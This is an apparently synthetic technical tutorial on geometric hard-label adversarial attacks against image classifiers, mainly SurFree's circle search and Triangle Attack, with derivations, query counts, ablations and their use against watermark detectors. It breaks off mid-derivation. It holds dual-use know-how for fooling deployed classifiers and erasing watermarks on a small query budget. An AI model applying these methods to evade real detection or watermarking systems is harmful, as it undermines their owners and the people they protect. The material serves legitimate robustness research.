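# Geometric searches along planes and circles in hard-label adversarial attacks

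## What a hard-label attacker sees and why queries matter

An adversarial example is an image with a small amount of carefully chosen noise added, which people still recognise correctly but an image classifier gets wrong. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe how VGG-19, an object-recognition neural network, might label a photograph "tiger cat" and then, after a slight change to the pixel values, "bus". In a hard-label attack, the attacker tries to construct such an image by submitting pictures to the classifier and reading back only its top predicted label. Much of the literature calls these attacks "decision-based".

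The first hard-label attack that worked on large photographs needed around a million queries for a single image. Since 2020, geometric attacks have aimed to use only hundreds or a few thousand. These attacks search two-dimensional slices of the space of images, along circles, tangent lines or the sides of triangles. They all assume that a surface separates the images the classifier gets right from the images it gets wrong. The attacker can locate single points on that surface but never sees the whole.

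### One label per query

Most other attackers have more information. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image shifts the classifier's scores fastest. A score-based attacker sees the predicted probabilities and can measure how they move when the image changes a little. A transfer attacker trains a substitute model, attacks that, and hopes the result also fools the real one. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks that don't use the classifier's weights, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) rank the hard-label setting as more restricted than the score-based and transfer settings. Almost everywhere in image space, a small change leaves the label the same, so a hard-label attacker usually can't tell from a query whether the change brought the image closer to being misclassified.

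This restriction is realistic because medical-imaging systems and commercial APIs (services that developers call over the internet) often withhold confidence scores deliberately. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to privacy regulation and the limited resources of mobile devices.

Formally, an image is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For the usual format in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, $D = 3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$. The attacker begins with a source image $x_s$ that the classifier labels correctly, and wants to solve

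$$\min_x \|x - x_s\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x) = 1,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is $1$ if the attack succeeds at $x$ and $-1$ if it fails. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack only one label counts, chosen in advance, and this is much harder when there are many classes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found roughly a tenfold gap between the two goals, at equal numbers of queries, in how far the altered image ended up from the source.

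That distance, $\|x - x_s\|_2$, is the distortion. It is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and dividing it by $\sqrt{D}$ gives a typical change per pixel value. For an ImageNet picture, a distortion of 10 is a typical change of about 6.6 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The query budget is the number of images the attacker may submit. Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping it small. Services limit the rate of requests (Google's vision API allowed 1,800 a minute at the time), may treat many near-identical images as fraud, and charge for each call. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) made the budget their central criterion in *SurFree*. They report that hard-label attacks had gone from a million queries, in the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, to tens of thousands and then a few thousand, but that no hard-label paper had yet reported ImageNet results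 below one thousand. They therefore judge an attack by the lowest distortion it has reached after $k$ queries, and by the share of images it brings under a given distortion within a fixed budget.

### From a wrong answer to the boundary

An attacker can easily get a wrong answer if distortion does not matter. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the source image with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they take any image of the target class. In both cases, the result is the first adversarial image, $y$.

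The classifier's answer must change somewhere on the straight line between $y$ and $x_s$, and the attacker finds the place by binary search. The attacker submits the midpoint. If it is adversarial, the search continues in the half nearer the source image; if not, in the half nearer $y$. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, uses a much finer tolerance of $D^{-3/2}$, which takes 26 halvings for an ImageNet picture. The attacker keeps the adversarial end of the last interval, called a boundary point because it lies on the decision boundary to within the tolerance. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, which may not be the one closest to the source image.

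How close a boundary point is to the source image depends on the line searched to find it. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues looks for closer points by taking a random walk. At each step it draws a random perturbation and adjusts it so that the image moves sideways, staying at the same distance from the source. If the result is still adversarial, the attack takes a small step towards the source and checks the label again. It discards any move that loses the adversarial label. It also tunes the size of the sideways step so that about half of those moves stay adversarial, the proportion expected where the boundary is approximately flat. Although the attack uses only labels, with enough queries its final distortions rivalled those of white-box attacks.

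The waste lies in the discarded moves. A perturbation that falls on the wrong side of the boundary still tells the attacker something about which way the boundary faces, and the Boundary Attack makes no use of it. (The idea of using it is older than the attack. Maho and colleagues trace binary search to the boundary, gradient estimation and dimension reduction back to attacks on digital watermark detectors, in a literature that begins in 1997.)

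### The flat-boundary approximation

The direction the decision boundary faces matters because all the geometric attacks, in some form, treat the boundary close to a boundary point $x_b$ as a hyperplane, the high-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane. Its normal vector $n$ has length 1, is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and points to the adversarial side. Under this simplification, an image $x$ is adversarial when $n^\top(x - x_b) \geq 0$.

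Under this approximation the best adversarial image has a simple formula. To reach the hyperplane from $x_s$, any change must cover the distance $n^\top(x_b - x_s)$ along the normal. Movement in any other direction adds length without bringing the image nearer the boundary. So the closest adversarial image is the foot of the perpendicular from the source image:

$$x^\star = x_s + \big(n^\top (x_b - x_s)\big)\, n.$$

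If $d$ is the current distortion and $\psi$ is the angle between the normal $n$ and the line from $x_s$ to $x_b$, the new distortion is $d\cos\psi$. For example, if $d = 20$ and $\psi = 60^\circ$, the new distortion is 10. The attacker knows $x_s$, $x_b$ and $d$, but not $n$.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) treats the decision boundary as locally flat because earlier measurements found that it has low average curvature near natural images. The paper also proves that repeatedly moving to the boundary along the normal converges to the smallest possible distortion, provided that the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than that distortion and the attacker knows each normal exactly. Real boundaries bend a little, so one step along even an exact normal misses the optimum, and the attacker has to repeat the procedure from each new boundary point. The flat approximation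 is less accurate for targeted attacks, where the boundary tends to bend more sharply.

### Spending queries on the normal

HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) all estimate the normal in the same way. The attacker adds each of $B$ small random perturbations $u_1, \dots, u_B$ to the boundary point $x_b$, submits the results, and computes $\sum_i \phi(x_b + \delta u_i)\,u_i$, where $\delta$ sets the size of the perturbations. Perturbations that stay adversarial enter the sum as they are, and the others enter with their sign reversed. If the boundary is flat, every term then points towards the adversarial side, so the components along the normal add up while the rest largely cancel. The estimate is this sum rescaled to length 1. HopSkipJump and QEBA then step from the boundary point in that direction and run a binary search back towards the source image, while GeoDA starts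 from the source image and follows the estimated normal until the label changes. Each estimate takes many queries. HopSkipJump uses $100\sqrt{t}$ in iteration $t$, and GeoDA increases the number by about 40 per cent each time, since errors in the normal do more harm late in the attack. The queried points are all close to $x_b$, at nearly the same distance from the source image, so none of them can improve the result by much and the distortion stays level until the estimate is finished. When Maho and colleagues plotted average distortion against the number of queries, the curves of all three attacks showed long plateaus.

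What the attacker gets for those queries is a rough direction. Li and colleagues prove that, for very small and mutually perpendicular probes, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true normal is

$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions from which the attacker draws the probes, $\rho$ is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies within those dimensions, and $c$ is a constant between $2/\pi$ and 1. With 100 probes in the full pixel space of an ImageNet picture, $\rho = 1$ and the cosine comes to about 0.02. The estimate is then almost 89 degrees away from the true normal. It is still useful: a single random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with the normal, in one sense or the other.

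### Why fewer dimensions help

According to the formula, an attacker can save queries by drawing probes from fewer dimensions, which raises the cosine as long as those dimensions keep enough of the gradient. The usual choice is a low-frequency subspace. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to fine and grainy. Setting the coefficients of all but the smooth patterns to zero and transforming back gives image changes without fine grain.

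Li and colleagues report that a well-chosen subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions could hold half of the gradient's length. By their formula, this doubles the cosine to about 0.04, though they give 0.06. A random subspace of the same size would hold only a quarter of the gradient's length and provide no gain, so it matters which dimensions the attacker keeps. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) also found this in experiments that compared perturbations restricted to different frequency bands. It attributed the advantage to the low frequencies themselves, not to the smaller search space.

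An attacker confined to smooth changes can't reach the closest adversarial image if that image contains fine grain. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018), a white-box attack restricted to one sixty-fourth of the dimensions still fooled the classifier on every image, but with about three times the mean squared error of the unrestricted attack, or roughly 1.7 times the distortion. An attacker with few queries will usually accept the larger distortion, but one with tens of thousands may not.

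### Attacks with and without an estimated normal

Low-frequency subspaces also help attackers who never estimate a normal. SurFree draws a random smooth direction, forms the plane that contains this direction, the source image and the current boundary point, and searches for a closer boundary point along a circle in that plane. Maho and colleagues argue for skipping the normal estimate because of how HopSkipJump behaved with fewer probes. Its estimates were worse and each improvement was smaller, but improvements came more often and the attack was no slower overall. SurFree therefore uses no queries to estimate the normal and tries more directions instead.

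*Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also picks random planes and avoids gradient estimation. It works directly on the low-frequency coefficients and proposes new images as corners of triangles. After the starting point, it doesn't require each new image to lie on the decision boundary, which saves the queries that other attacks use to return to it.

Tangent Attack, from *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021), estimates the normal, unlike Triangle Attack, which is also abbreviated "TA". It keeps HopSkipJump's probes but changes the step that follows, choosing a better point in the plane that contains the estimated normal and the line to the source image. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) searches along a circle in the same plane, and its variant CGBA-H adapts the search to the sharper boundaries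 of targeted attacks. CDBA, from *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025), adds an estimate of how the boundary bends within the plane. All four methods need a new batch of probes at every iteration.

The two groups disagree about how best to use queries. Reza and colleagues say their results refute SurFree's claim that an attacker saves queries by not estimating the normal. Geometry partly supports them. If the boundary is flat, a plane through the source image that contains the true normal also contains the closest adversarial image, and a random plane almost never does. But the attacker has only an estimate of the normal. Sun concedes that with far fewer probes than dimensions, nothing guarantees that the estimate is perpendicular to the boundary, even within the chosen plane. An attacker therefore has to choose between trying a few planes picked with some care, at a hundred or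 more queries each, and trying many random planes that each take far fewer queries.

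## SurFree: searching a circle in a random plane

SurFree is the extreme case of the second option. It picks every plane at random, typically spends six to ten queries in each, and then either moves to a closer boundary point or abandons the plane. Because the planes are random, the attack depends on reducing distortion as much as possible in each one. Maho and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a flat boundary.

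### The plane and its unknown angle

Let $d$ be the current distortion and $u = (x_b - x_s)/d$ the direction from the source image to the boundary point, scaled to length 1. The attacker draws a random direction $v$, also of length 1 and perpendicular to $u$. The source image together with $u$ and $v$ fixes a plane, and polar coordinates around the source image describe every point in it:

$$z(\alpha, \theta) = x_s + d(1-\alpha)\,(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v).$$

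Here $\theta$ is the angle from the line to the current boundary point, and $\alpha$ is the fraction by which the distortion would fall. If $z(0.1, \theta)$ is adversarial, the distortion falls by 10 per cent. Setting both parameters to zero gives $x_b$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the source image.

A flat boundary cuts this plane in a straight line through $x_b$. Let $n$ be the unit normal of that line, lying in the plane and pointing to the adversarial side, and let $\psi$ be the angle from $u$ to $n$:

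$$n = \cos\psi\, u + \sin\psi\, v.$$

The angle $\psi$ is measured inside the plane, so it equals the angle to the boundary's full normal $N$ only if the plane contains $N$. It lies strictly between $-90^\circ$ and $90^\circ$ because the source image is on the non-adversarial side of the line. The attacker knows nothing else about $\psi$, not even its sign.

A point $z$ in the plane is adversarial when $n^\top(z - x_b) \geq 0$. Putting in the expressions for $z$ and $n$ turns this into

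$$(1-\alpha)(\cos\theta\cos\psi + \sin\theta\sin\psi) \geq \cos\psi.$$

Since $\cos\psi$ is positive, the attacker can divide by it. For a positive $\theta$, rearranging gives

$$\frac{1 - (1-\alpha)\cos\theta}{(1-\alpha)\sin\theta} \;\leq\; \tan\psi,$$

and a negative $\theta$ gives the mirror image of the same condition. The left side contains only numbers that the attacker chooses, and the right side contains only the unknown angle. The attacker can therefore make the left side as small as possible in advance, without a single query, and the result is the best choice whatever $\psi$ is.

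The left side of the condition is positive whenever $\alpha$ is, so $\theta$ must have the same sign as $\psi$, and no candidate on the other side of $u$ can succeed. Moving straight towards the source image ($\theta = 0$) always fails, since those points lie on the source's side of the line. If $\psi = 0$, no candidate in the plane can succeed, because the line is perpendicular to $u$ and $x_b$ is already the closest adversarial point in that plane.

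### Why the best candidates lie on a circle

Suppose the attacker wants to save a given fraction $\alpha$ and needs the angle most likely to succeed. The derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ has the same sign as $(1-\alpha) - \cos\theta$, so the left side falls until $\cos\theta = 1 - \alpha$ and rises afterwards. At that minimum it equals $\tan\theta$, and the condition becomes $\tan\theta \leq \tan\psi$, or $\theta \leq \psi$.

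Tying the distance to the angle in this way leaves one candidate for each angle:

$$z^\star(\theta) = x_s + d\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v).$$

These points form a circle. The step from $x_s$ to $z^\star(\theta)$ runs along $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$, and the step from $z^\star(\theta)$ to $x_b$ is $d\sin\theta\,(\sin\theta\,u - \cos\theta\,v)$, so the two steps are perpendicular. By Thales's theorem, $z^\star(\theta)$ lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment from the source image $x_s$ to the boundary point $x_b$. The circle is centred at the segment's midpoint and has radius $d/2$. It passes through $x_b$ at $\theta = 0$ and through $x_s$ at $\theta = \pm 90^\circ$.

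A short calculation gives the signed distance of each point on the circle from the boundary line, positive on the adversarial side:

$$n^\top\big(z^\star(\theta) - x_b\big) = d\,\sin\theta\,\sin(\psi - \theta).$$

If $\psi$ is positive, the product is positive for $\theta$ between 0 and $\psi$, zero at $\psi$, and negative from there to the source image. It is also negative for every negative $\theta$. An attacker who follows the circle from $x_b$ on the side of positive $\theta$ therefore passes through adversarial images, crosses the boundary once, and meets no more of them. The other side has none. Binary search relies on this single crossing. If the point at $20^\circ$ is adversarial, so is every point at a smaller angle on that side, and if the point at $40^\circ$ is not, the attacker can discard everything beyond it.

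The crossing is also the best point in the plane. At $\theta = \psi$ the formula for the candidates gives

$$z^\star(\psi) = x_s + d\cos\psi\; n,$$

which is the foot of the perpendicular from the source image to the boundary line, at distance $d\cos\psi$. A binary search along a straight line stops wherever that line happens to meet the boundary. Along this circle, it stops at the closest adversarial point that the plane contains.

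SurFree's circle determines both the sideways step and the step towards the source, which the Boundary Attack chooses separately. If the boundary is flat, a sideways move at constant distance from the source stays adversarial for any angle up to $2\psi$, so the attacker learns little from a successful move about how far it can then move inwards.

### Two planes worked through

SurFree starts with a maximum angle of $30^\circ$ and tests up to six points on the circle, at $30^\circ$, $-30^\circ$, $20^\circ$, $-20^\circ$, $10^\circ$ and $-10^\circ$, in that order. It stops at the first adversarial point and refines the angle from there by bisection.

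If $\psi = 35^\circ$, the first test succeeds because 30 is less than 35, and the distortion falls to $10\cos 30^\circ = 8.66$. The attack then bisects between $30^\circ$ and $40^\circ$ and converges to $35^\circ$, where the distortion is $10\cos 35^\circ = 8.19$. About five halvings give the required precision, so the search in this plane uses around six queries and reduces the distortion by 18 per cent.

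If $\psi = 12^\circ$, the tests at $30^\circ$ and $20^\circ$ fail because they overshoot, and those at $-30^\circ$ and $-20^\circ$ fail because they are on the wrong side. The fifth test, at $10^\circ$, succeeds. Bisection between $10^\circ$ and $20^\circ$ ends near $12^\circ$, at a distortion of 9.78. Searching this plane uses around ten queries and reduces the distortion by about 2 per cent. If $\psi$ were $5^\circ$, all six tests would fail and the attack would move on without any improvement, but it would have missed only a small reduction, to 9.96.

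The adversarial arc is also more fragile when the angle is small. By the signed-distance formula, every point on the arc is within $d\sin^2(\psi/2)$ of the boundary line. This maximum distance is 0.90 in the first plane and 0.11 in the second, so a slight bend in the boundary could make the second arc disappear.

### The algorithm

SurFree finds its first boundary point in much the same way as HopSkipJump and then repeats the following steps.

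SurFree first draws a random pattern and uses the Gram-Schmidt procedure to make it perpendicular to $u$ and to as many as 100 of the most recently used directions. The procedure subtracts the pattern's component along each of these directions, then rescales what remains to length 1 to give $v$.

The next step is called the sign search because it determines toward which side of $u$ the boundary leans. With maximum angle $\theta_{\max}$, the attack tests $\theta_{\max}$, $-\theta_{\max}$, $\tfrac23\theta_{\max}$, $-\tfrac23\theta_{\max}$, $\tfrac13\theta_{\max}$ and $-\tfrac13\theta_{\max}$, in that order. Because it tests larger angles first, the first success gives the largest reduction in distortion available among the tested angles.

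When an angle succeeds, the attack bisects between it and the next larger angle, which is $\theta_{\max}/3$ further out. The bisection takes at most ten steps and stops early once the remaining range is below 1 per cent of $d$. If the first angle tried succeeds, the attack searches up to $\tfrac43\theta_{\max}$ without having tested that outer end. At the initial setting, a plane with $\psi = 50^\circ$ would therefore yield a step of only $40^\circ$.

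Finally, the attack adjusts $\theta_{\max}$, multiplying it by 0.98 after a plane in which all six tests fail and dividing it by 0.98 after a success. These changes cancel out when successes and failures are equally common, so $\theta_{\max}$ drifts towards the value at which about half the planes yield an improvement. The smallest tested angle, $\theta_{\max}/3$, therefore follows the middle of the range of angles that the boundary currently allows.

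The adjustment is slow. To get from $30^\circ$ down to $20^\circ$, the attack needs about 20 more failures than successes, and each failure uses six queries. Maho and colleagues nevertheless report that the exact rate, here 2 per cent, makes no significant difference to the results as long as it is above zero. They also found no benefit in testing more than three angles on each side, since the bisection refines the angle anyway.

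### From one plane to the next

The best point in a random plane is rarely the best point overall, but if the boundary is flat in all dimensions, searching a sequence of perpendicular planes leads to the closest adversarial image.

Take a full set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_{D-1}$, all perpendicular to the first direction $u_1$. It is possible to write the normal $N$ in terms of one angle per direction, in the way that latitude and longitude describe a point on a globe. Its component along $u_1$ is then a product of cosines:

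$$N^\top u_1 = \cos\psi_1\cos\psi_2\cdots\cos\psi_{D-1}.$$

The circle search in the first plane, spanned by $u_1$ and $v_1$, finds the angle $\psi_1$. It multiplies the distortion by $\cos\psi_1$ and turns the line to the source image into a new direction, $u_2$, which is the normal of the boundary line in that plane. The component of $N$ along $u_2$ is the same product without its first factor:

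$$N^\top u_2 = \cos\psi_2\cdots\cos\psi_{D-1} \;\geq\; N^\top u_1.$$

Each further plane removes one more cosine from the product. When none are left, the product is 1, so the line from the source image to the boundary point runs along the normal and the distortion is $d\,(N^\top u_1)$. This is the perpendicular distance from the source image to the boundary, and no adversarial image can be closer to the source.

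The product of the distortion and $N^\top u$ stays constant, so a plane search that divides the distortion by some factor multiplies the alignment with the normal by the same factor. The derivation also explains the Gram-Schmidt step. Once the attack has fully searched a direction, $u$ already contains the part of $N$ along it, so any component of a new pattern along that direction would be wasted. The saving is small for a large image, because random directions are already almost perpendicular. In 75,000 dimensions, a random pattern has less than 4 per cent of its length in the span of 100 earlier directions, compared with about 36 per cent for an image of 784 pixels.

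The best order would take the planes with the largest angles first, but an attacker would have to know $N$ to do that. The proof also requires $D - 1$ planes, which is more than 150,000 for an ImageNet picture. It guarantees where the search ends up, but not how far it gets in a thousand queries.

### How large the angle is in high dimension

The speed depends on how large $\psi$ typically is in a random plane. Maho and colleagues don't estimate this, but the geometry above allows a rough calculation. The projection of $N$ onto the plane is $(N^\top u)\,u + (N^\top v)\,v$, and rescaling it to length 1 gives $n = \cos\psi\,u + \sin\psi\,v$. Comparing the two expressions yields

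$$\tan\psi = \frac{N^\top v}{N^\top u}.$$

The denominator measures how closely the current direction aligns with the normal, and the numerator measures the same for a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, the numerator is very small. If the part of $N$ orthogonal to $u$ is spread evenly over the $m$ dimensions from which the attacker draws $v$, then $N^\top v$ has a typical size of $\sqrt{1 - (N^\top u)^2}\,/\sqrt{m}$.

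If $N^\top u = 0.1$ and the search uses all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image, the numerator is about 0.0026 and $\psi$ is typically about $1.5^\circ$. With 7,500 dimensions, a twentieth as many, the numerator is about 0.0115 and the angle is typically about $6.6^\circ$. The table also covers a worse and a better alignment under the same assumption.

| $N^\top u$ | Typical $\psi$, 150,528 dimensions | Cut in distortion | Typical $\psi$, 7,500 dimensions | Cut in distortion |
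|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.3° | 0.8% | 30° | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1.5° | 0.03% | 6.6° | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.3° | 0.001% | 1.1° | 0.02% |

An attack that starts from a noisy copy of the source image begins near the top of this table, where the line to the first boundary point is almost perpendicular to the normal. Even a random direction then gives a sizeable angle. Each success aligns the line more closely with the normal, which makes the next angle smaller, so progress is fast at first and slows later.

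Searching $k$ perpendicular planes to the end raises the squared alignment $(N^\top u)^2$ by the sum of the squared components $(N^\top v_i)^2$, which is roughly $k/m$. An attack that starts at $N^\top u = 0.1$ in 7,500 dimensions needs about 230 planes, or very roughly 2,000 queries, to halve the distortion, and about 910 more planes to halve it again. In the full pixel space, the first halving takes around 4,600 planes.

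The same calculation supports abandoning planes with small angles, as SurFree does. For small angles, the saving is proportional to $\psi^2$. If $N^\top v$ follows a normal distribution, the half of the planes with the smaller angles contributes only about 7 per cent of the total saving, so the attack loses little by skipping them.

Measurements suggest that the assumption of an even spread is somewhat pessimistic. Under it, searching ten times as many planes can reduce the distortion by at most a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. Maho and colleagues report that SurFree's mean distortion on ImageNet fell from about 10 at 1,000 queries to 2.72 at 10,000, a factor of almost four. Real boundaries bend, so an attack that moves along one may find points closer to the source image than the original flat approximation allows. The normal may also be concentrated in some of the searched dimensions.

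### Convex boundaries and the interpolation option

On a curved boundary, the angle found in one plane stops being correct as the attack searches the others, so one pass over the directions isn't enough. Maho and colleagues treat SurFree as a form of coordinate descent, a standard optimisation method that improves one coordinate at a time while holding the others fixed. If the boundary surface is smooth and convex, repeatedly cycling through all the directions converges to a local minimum of the distortion.

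On convergence speed, the SurFree paper cites a 2012 analysis by Yurii Nesterov, which shows that coordinate descent with randomly chosen coordinates converges, on average, at essentially the rate that ordinary gradient descent guarantees in the worst case. But a step of gradient descent requires far more queries from a hard-label attacker than a circle search does. The SurFree paper does not pursue this comparison further, but says that it deserves investigation. The theory also does not closely match practice, because an attack with a thousand queries never completes one pass over the directions, and a neural network's boundary need not be convex.

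For gently curved boundaries SurFree has an optional extra step. Suppose that the bisection has ended at angle $\theta^\star$. The attack now knows two boundary points in the plane, one at angle 0 and distance $d$, and one at angle $\theta^\star$ and distance $d\cos\theta^\star$. It finds a third by going to the point halfway along the arc, at angle $\theta^\star/2$, and running a binary search from there straight towards the source image. Let $\delta$ be the distance at which that search stops. A parabola through the three distances has its lowest point at

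$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta^\star}{4}\cdot\frac{4\delta - d(\cos\theta^\star + 3)}{2\delta - d(\cos\theta^\star + 1)}.$$

The attack runs one more binary search towards the source image at this angle and keeps the closest boundary point it has found.

For instance, let $d = 10$ and $\theta^\star = 20^\circ$, so the distortion is now 9.40. If the boundary were flat, the extra search at $10^\circ$ would stop at 9.54. If it stops at 9.50 instead, the boundary bulges slightly towards the source image. The formula then gives an angle of $17.6^\circ$, where the parabola predicts a distortion of 9.39. The attack has run two extra binary searches to reduce the distortion by about 0.1%. The reduction would be larger with a stronger bulge and zero with a flat boundary.

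### Which parts of the method matter

Maho and colleagues tested SurFree's components on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The target network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified 99.14 per cent of the digits correctly. They compared four variants of the attack on 100 images, with up to 1,000 queries per image. One was the standard attack, one skipped the bisection after the sign search, and the other two added interpolation to each of these. All four drew their directions from the full pixel space.

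Skipping the bisection saved queries, but the distortions were competitive only at the beginning. After that the standard attack did better because it reduces the distortion as far as it can along each successful direction. Interpolation sometimes reduced distortion a lot, depending on the direction, but its two additional binary searches slowed the attack overall. It also made the results less consistent across 20 attacks on the same image. The researchers chose the version with bisection and without interpolation.

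They conclude that the flat approximation is good enough to reduce distortion quickly. The experiment supports this for a small network and small images, but they report no test of the same four variants on ImageNet, where curvature could matter more.

On ImageNet they instead studied the choice of patterns from which the attack draws its random directions. The target was ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network with 69.76 per cent accuracy, and the source images came from 350 randomly selected images that it classified correctly. To make a pattern, the attack sets each DCT coefficient in a chosen low-frequency share to $-1$, 0 or 1 at random, and sets the rest to zero.

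The transform can cover the whole image, as in QEBA and GeoDA, or separate blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as in JPEG. The attack can also multiply each random value by a function of the source image's coefficient at that frequency. This puts more of the change where the image already has strong detail, which makes the change harder to see. With the identity function, the multiplier is the size of the coefficient. The hyperbolic tangent is almost the same for small coefficients but levels off at 1 for large ones.

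| Patterns | Shaping | Share of coefficients | Mean distortion, 100 queries | Mean distortion, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | none | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Whole-image DCT | none | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| Whole-image DCT | none | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| 8×8 DCT | none | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8×8 DCT | none | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8×8 DCT | identity | 50% | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| 8×8 DCT | identity | 25% | 20.29 | 12.22 |
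| 8×8 DCT | tanh | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| 8×8 DCT | tanh | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

SurFree's default is the 8×8 transform with half the coefficients and tanh shaping. It has the lowest distortion at 100 queries, and at 1,000 it reaches 10.22, compared with 17.20 for random pixel patterns. Using a quarter of the coefficients without shaping does slightly better at 1,000 queries, but the researchers prioritized small query budgets. The identity function did worse because, in pictures with sharp edges, it put too much of the change into a few large coefficients.

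Most of the improvement comes from the switch to blocks. With half the coefficients and no shaping, going from the whole-image transform to the 8×8 transform lowers the distortion at 1,000 queries from 15.35 to 10.69. Adding tanh shaping lowers it by only another 0.47. Both transforms keep half the dimensions, so the number of dimensions can't be the cause. The paper attributes the improvement to the block transform's better balance between locating a pattern in space and in frequency, but doesn't test this separately.

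The result for a quarter of the whole-image coefficients is harder to explain. These patterns did worse than raw pixels, although they should have given larger angles and faster progress if only the number of dimensions mattered. Maho and colleagues suggest that the attack had lost too many frequencies, so the closest image it could reach was further away. That limit should hold the attack back late in the search, but it was already behind after 100 queries. In the same paper, QEBA reached a mean distortion of 2.09 at 10,000 queries with the same quarter of the coefficients, so there were much closer adversarial images to find. Reza and colleagues also found that SurFree gains little from aggressive reduction. It did best with a reduction factor of 2, while their own attack, CGBA, which estimates the normal, did best with 4 or 8.

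### Origins in watermark removal

SurFree takes the idea of following a boundary in random directions from attacks on digital watermarks. A watermark is a signal hidden in an image, and its detector is a classifier with two outputs, marked and unmarked. An attacker who queries the detector to erase the mark with as little damage to the image as possible faces the same problem as an untargeted hard-label attacker.

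Between December 2005 and June 2006, the contest Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) challenged researchers to do this for three 512 by 512 pixel pictures. For the first three months, entrants had only the detectors' yes-or-no answers, and the organisers initially limited daily calls. Piva and Barni (2007), in *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest*, report that the most successful approach was the sensitivity attack, which explores how the detector's answer changes around the boundary. Several entrants adapted it to limited time and communication.

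SurFree derives directly from one of these modifications. Earl (2007), in *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information*, followed the boundary of the detection region instead of estimating its normal, and scaled the search directions by a model of what the eye overlooks. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) reports that Earl removed the three watermarks with slightly more than 1,500 detector calls. A typical pixel changed by 3 to 5 grey levels out of 255.

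Comesaña and Pérez-González did estimate a gradient, with an attack that changes one pixel at a time slightly and uses a separate bisection for each to measure how far the boundary has moved. One full round over all 262,144 pixels left a typical change of less than half a grey level. With only 4,096 pixels, the change was still below about 2.6 levels. They could make so many calls because they had guessed the secret key and ran the detector on their own computers. Much as with SurFree and its competitors, avoiding the gradient gave a usable result earlier but a worse final result than estimating it.

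SurFree takes the shaping of its patterns and the interpolation option from Earl's work, but the coupling of angle and distance that produces the circle is new. One of SurFree's authors, Teddy Furon, had also worked on breaking the BOWS watermark. The two methods seem to be fast for different reasons. Comesaña and Pérez-González thought perceptual scaling was a major reason Earl needed so few calls, whereas in SurFree's ablation the shaping contributed little beyond what the block transform had already achieved.

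Researchers have since brought the newer geometric attacks back to watermarking. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) applies Triangle Attack to detectors for watermarked video by treating all the frames of a clip as one large image. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) used CGBA with 2,000 queries per image and kept only the lowest 1.25 per cent of DCT frequencies, citing SurFree for this restriction. They attacked two watermarks that use neural detectors, as well as Broken Arrows, a 2008 scheme that Furon designed with Patrick Bas. Erasing Broken Arrows from every image required a distortion more than five times as large as for the other two.

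This surprised them, because Broken Arrows meets the attack's assumption of a locally flat boundary. They suspect the first boundary points, which lay further from the starting image than those for one of the neural detectors, because a poor start predicts slow progress. Much of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that the Broken Arrows boundary is further away. Flatness lets a circle search find the nearest boundary point in each plane, but that point can still be far from the starting image. Even with full knowledge of the detector and its key, removing the Broken Arrows mark took roughly ten times the distortion that sufficed for the neural detectors.

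Gesny and Giboulot also changed how CGBA divides its queries. The search for a new boundary point used about ten queries per iteration for every watermark they attacked. They allowed only two queries for each estimate of the normal, compared with the hundred that HopSkipJump starts with, following a 2024 theoretical analysis they wrote with Furon.

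## Triangle Attack: choosing angles without returning to the boundary

Triangle Attack, like SurFree, searches one random plane after another without estimating the normal, but it uses fewer queries per plane. SurFree uses six queries before it abandons a plane and around ten when an improvement is hard to find. Triangle Attack uses two before it abandons a plane and never more than six. Wang and colleagues save these queries by testing fewer angles and by not returning each new image to the decision boundary before the next step, which most hard-label attacks had done since the Boundary Attack.

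### The triangle and its angles

The source image $x_s$, the current adversarial image $x_t$ and the next candidate $x'$ form a triangle. Let $\beta$ be the angle at $x_s$ and $\alpha$ the angle at $x'$. The angle at $x_t$ is then $\pi - \alpha - \beta$.

The side from the source image to the current image has length $d$, the current distortion, and lies opposite $\alpha$. The side from the source image to the candidate has length $d'$, the new distortion, and lies opposite the angle at $x_t$. By the law of sines, each side is proportional to the sine of the opposite angle, so

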